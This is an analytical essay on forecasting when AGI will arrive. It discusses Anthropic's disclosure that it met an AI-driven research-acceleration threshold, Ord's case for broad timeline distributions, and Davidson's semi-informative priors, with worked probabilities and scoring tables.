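Anthropic has sometimes noticed an acceleration late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the company's filing to investors. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

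### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

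It makes sense to count expectations. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that produced it is over, so a company that waits for those scores will take its precautions late. But a threshold that depends on expectations is also a forecast, and outsiders can't check how accurate this one is. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

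Outsiders reached the conclusion itself almost as early as insiders. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this view. On November 6, four days before Anthropic's statement, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it. She works at METR but had read only the public version of the assessment.

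### Three signs from 2017

Yudkowsky's essay also lists what leading AI researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing for themselves how to build it with current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, and being impressed by AI in ways that still felt magical. He did not expect any of these to produce agreement in time.

By late 2026 some researchers thought they could see how to build AGI, but many didn't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor, but says "we are not there yet" and that this outcome isn't inevitable. Researchers who think today's systems lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training, still can't say how to reach AGI. But Wiblin points out that agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on such obstacles.

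Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast, so writing code was evidently not the only bottleneck in research. As AI takes over the coding, staff at AI companies spend more of their time on what it can't do. Their work may therefore keep feeling difficult until AI can do nearly all of it, as Yudkowsky predicted.

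AI has begun to impress experts. Karpathy called it an "alien tool," and mathematicians were similarly impressed by the proofs of October and November. But Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI that seemed this smart in conversation would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader of his essay asked whether seeming pretty smart in conversation made it an AGI. By most definitions it didn't, so this sign came years too early to work as an alarm.

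None of the signs produced agreement. Even after agents had taken over much of the coding, the median forecast of the spring 2026 expert panel was 2050, and in July Wiblin still found optimists and sceptics divided over how well AI would cope with messy real-world work. METR's report greatly changed some people's views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, but it also has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

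Yudkowsky has so far been wrong about who would be sceptical. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end. Instead, Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to manage the pace.

Anthropic's threshold was the closest thing to a fire alarm, because the company had defined it in advance and then announced that it had been met. But Anthropic made the announcement in a revised paragraph of a share prospectus, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

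## Is a broad probability distribution still a useful forecast?

Even after METR's report on Anthropic, well-informed people disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive. In an essay Forethought published earlier in 2026, Toby Ord recommends that readers adopt "broad timelines" instead of picking a side. By this he means a probability distribution wide enough to give real weight to both early and late arrival. He still assigns probabilities to dates without naming a single one, which the moderate version of the claim allows.

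### Why disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord argues for a broad distribution partly because informed people disagree. In early 2025, Amodei thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone who adopts a narrow range has to be confident that equally smart and informed people are wrong, but when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time.

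This works only if the judges are about equally good and are forecasting the same thing. Different definitions explain some of the gap between their forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Short-range accuracy doesn't distinguish the judges either. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

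Ord also points out that many experts' distributions are wide. Even Kokotajlo's, with its median of 2030, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

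Ord's own distribution is wider still. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gave Wiblin the same median in July 2026, and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

Since then, experts' distributions have come to support a broad forecast less strongly. In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder was only about three years wide. An automated coder is an easier target than AGI, and the forecast assumes that companies go as fast as they can. Still, a well-informed person can now hold a fairly narrow forecast.

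The group's distributions also left them badly surprised. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A forecaster can be very unsure about the date of AGI and still be overconfident about the next three months. Averaging several experts' forecasts doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

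### A forecast built from failed attempts

Ord's distribution draws on other people's opinions, which need a basis of their own. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to build a distribution without any opinion about how AGI would work. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what probabilities that person should assign to different arrival dates for AGI.

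He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last *d* days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and initially considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The answer is (*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

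For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and by 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of another failure is 65/66 in the next year, 66/67 in the year after that, and so on. Over sixteen years these fractions multiply to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this number because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, and ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The answer also shouldn't depend on whether someone counts in months or years, but if the trials were months, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

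His solution was to start with a much lower chance. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*. In the version he prefers, after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. With *N* at 100 it is 8.9%, and with *N* at 1,000 it is 1.5%.

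To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four reference classes, meaning groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some way:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
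| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than one success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed open | About 1/170 |

He settled on 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. He called all four arguments fairly weak. For example, the eleven technologies are all successes, so they can't show how often such projects fail.

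Mathematics had the best data, although Davidson thought it the least relevant reference class. It is now the hardest to use. In 2026, djbinder measured mathematicians and AI resolving leading problems about ninety times as fast as before. Anyone making the same forecast today would have to choose between a long record from before AI could do mathematics and a short one from after.

### How far the choices move the answer

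A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest system. Both were growing quickly, so they fit more trials into the years before 2036 and raise the estimate:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
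| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All of these are chances of AGI by 2036. The last column counts failures only from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Someone could instead argue for counting from 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. Weighting all those years equally cuts the 4% to 0.2%, because it adds almost seven thousand years of failure. Davidson thinks ancient years should count for less, since technology advanced so slowly, and that correction brings the estimate to about 3%.

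He combined the versions using weights he set by intuition, including a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Some of Davidson's inputs are already out of date. Training GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would reach $100 million by 2036, and his bold assumption was $100 billion. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading companies were spending between $100 million and $1 billion on a run by early 2026, so those companies reached the cautious figure about ten years early. In one version of the calculation, moving from the cautious assumption to the bold one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13%.

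But those are the chances as seen from 2020. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version has 70 failures and ten years left, and its estimate for 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%. AI has advanced considerably since GPT-3, but the formula counts those six years only as six more failures. Davidson wanted a starting point that people could adjust, so he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, which by 2026 is most of the useful evidence.

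Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains Davidson's model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the result "useless". Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by comparing his model with one in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. After a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because for all anyone knows only one step remains. This is a good answer to the complaint that research isn't a series of trials, but it doesn't address the starting probability, which Davidson himself calls the most important input and the hardest to pin down.

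### How much information is in a broad forecast?

Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution down by US presidential term. The table compares this distribution with a constant 2% chance per year, using the logarithmic score, where lower penalties are better. It assumes three years of the current term remained.

| AGI arrives | Kokotajlo | Flat 2% a year | Kokotajlo's penalty | Flat forecast's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
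| In the current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 6% | 1.27 | 2.83 |
| In the next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 7% | 1.05 | 2.62 |
| In the third term, to January 2037 | 13% | 7% | 2.04 | 2.70 |
| Later | 24% | 80% | 1.43 | 0.22 |

If AGI arrives in the next term, Kokotajlo's forecast does better by 1.57, because he gave that outcome almost five times the probability that the flat forecast did. If it arrives after the third term, the flat forecast does better by 1.20. On average, Kokotajlo's forecast does better if the real chance of AGI before 2037 is above roughly one half. Two people who both admit they can't name the year can therefore still disagree about whether the chance is that high.

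The flat forecast gives an 80% probability that AGI won't arrive for at least eleven years, so it is less modest than it may look from treating every year alike. Kokotajlo's probabilities are much closer to an even split across the four rows. A forecaster who gave each row 25% would have a penalty of 1.39 whatever happened, and if Kokotajlo's probabilities are right, his average penalty is 1.33. Even the 25% split isn't neutral, because one row covers all the time after January 2037.

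Davidson's central estimate is further away still, at an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the first three presidential terms, which end three weeks later, add up to 76%. Their definitions are similar. Most of the difference comes from Davidson leaving out what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. Someone who thinks those facts are weak evidence about AGI should stay near 8%.

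### Do the numbers only dress up ignorance?

Deutsch denies that anyone can assign probabilities to knowledge nobody has yet, so on his view these percentages are guesses that look more precise than they are. Davidson's work gives this objection some support. A reader may mistake "8%" for a measurement, but Davidson chose the weights by intuition, and the top of his range is eighteen times the bottom.

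Defenders reply that even rough numbers rule out confident claims in both directions. On Kokotajlo's distribution, someone who promises AGI by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being wrong. Someone who says AGI is decades away has to explain why the probability of it arriving in the next ten years is close to zero when informed people think it is large. Davidson adds that decades of failure to build AGI don't justify confidence that it is far off. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, a person would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

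The reply works against certainty but not against every sceptic, since Davidson's central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is compatible with thinking that AGI probably won't arrive this century. But the numbers do weaken the position of anyone who says that nobody can know the date and then plans as though AGI were fifty years away.

### Deciding without a date

Many decisions need only a rough probability. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if AGI arrives early is worth taking when the probability of early arrival is greater than *C*/*L*. A precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss is therefore worthwhile across Davidson's range of 1% to 18%. One that costs 5% is worthwhile if the probability is 8% or 18% but not if it is 1%, so that decision requires a narrower estimate.

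Ord recommends hedging, which means preparing for AI to arrive early more than the probability alone would justify, because people will be least ready for it then. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, to the point of betting on early arrival.

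Sarma and colleagues explain how precautions against AGI can go too far. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones, and rushed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups. Without a limit, the possibility of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. They suggest starting with measures that help whenever AGI comes, such as hiring government experts who can test AI systems. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it isn't.

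A broad distribution also means slow projects can still be worth doing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's distribution it would keep less than half, so it would need to be worth more than twice as much as a quick project to be the better choice. Ord thinks differences that large aren't rare. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best after allowing for AI about half the time.

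If AGI arrives late, the world will also be different by then. By 2035 the leading AI companies may have changed, China may make its own advanced chips, and the United States will have a president nobody can now predict. Ord told Wiblin that starting a European AI project is pointless if AGI is two years away but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. No single person can prepare equally for both cases, so Ord suggests that people specialize and together prepare for both early and late dates.

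The only response Ord rejects outright is waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until events are under way. Forecasts from autumn 2026 partly support his view. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters including Dwarkesh Patel, whose median for AI that learns on the job like a human had been 2032, moved to earlier dates in November. Lifland and colleagues now thought AI that outperforms experts might well arrive before 2028. If they are right, anyone who waited for that evidence has a year or two left to prepare; otherwise, the uncertainty still hasn't cleared.

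A government can instead decide in advance what would make it change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can finish several-week software projects on its own, or when it does more than half of AI research. They don't recommend automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy much.

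### Can a broad warning be proved wrong?

Many news reports treated the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, and Ord worries that people will dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes quietly, so he advises against naming a single year. A critic could answer that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, and that nobody alive today is likely to see the end of an interval that stretches to 100 years.

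Forecasters can answer some of this criticism by also making predictions that can be checked sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they worked hard to fill *AI 2027* with falsifiable claims, and they later reported that progress was slower than they had predicted. But near-term predictions test a forecaster's view of AI progress more than their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The distribution can also lose credibility, though slowly. Suppose a reader initially thinks Kokotajlo's forecast and the flat 2% a year are equally likely to be right. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, she should lower her probability that Kokotajlo's forecast is right from 50% to 43%. If it still hasn't arrived, that probability should fall to 30% by January 2033 and 23% by January 2037. A forecast concentrated on 2027 would lose nearly all its credibility if that one year passed without AGI. "Could be tomorrow,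 could be decades" can't be tested this way because it gives no probabilities to compare with what happened.
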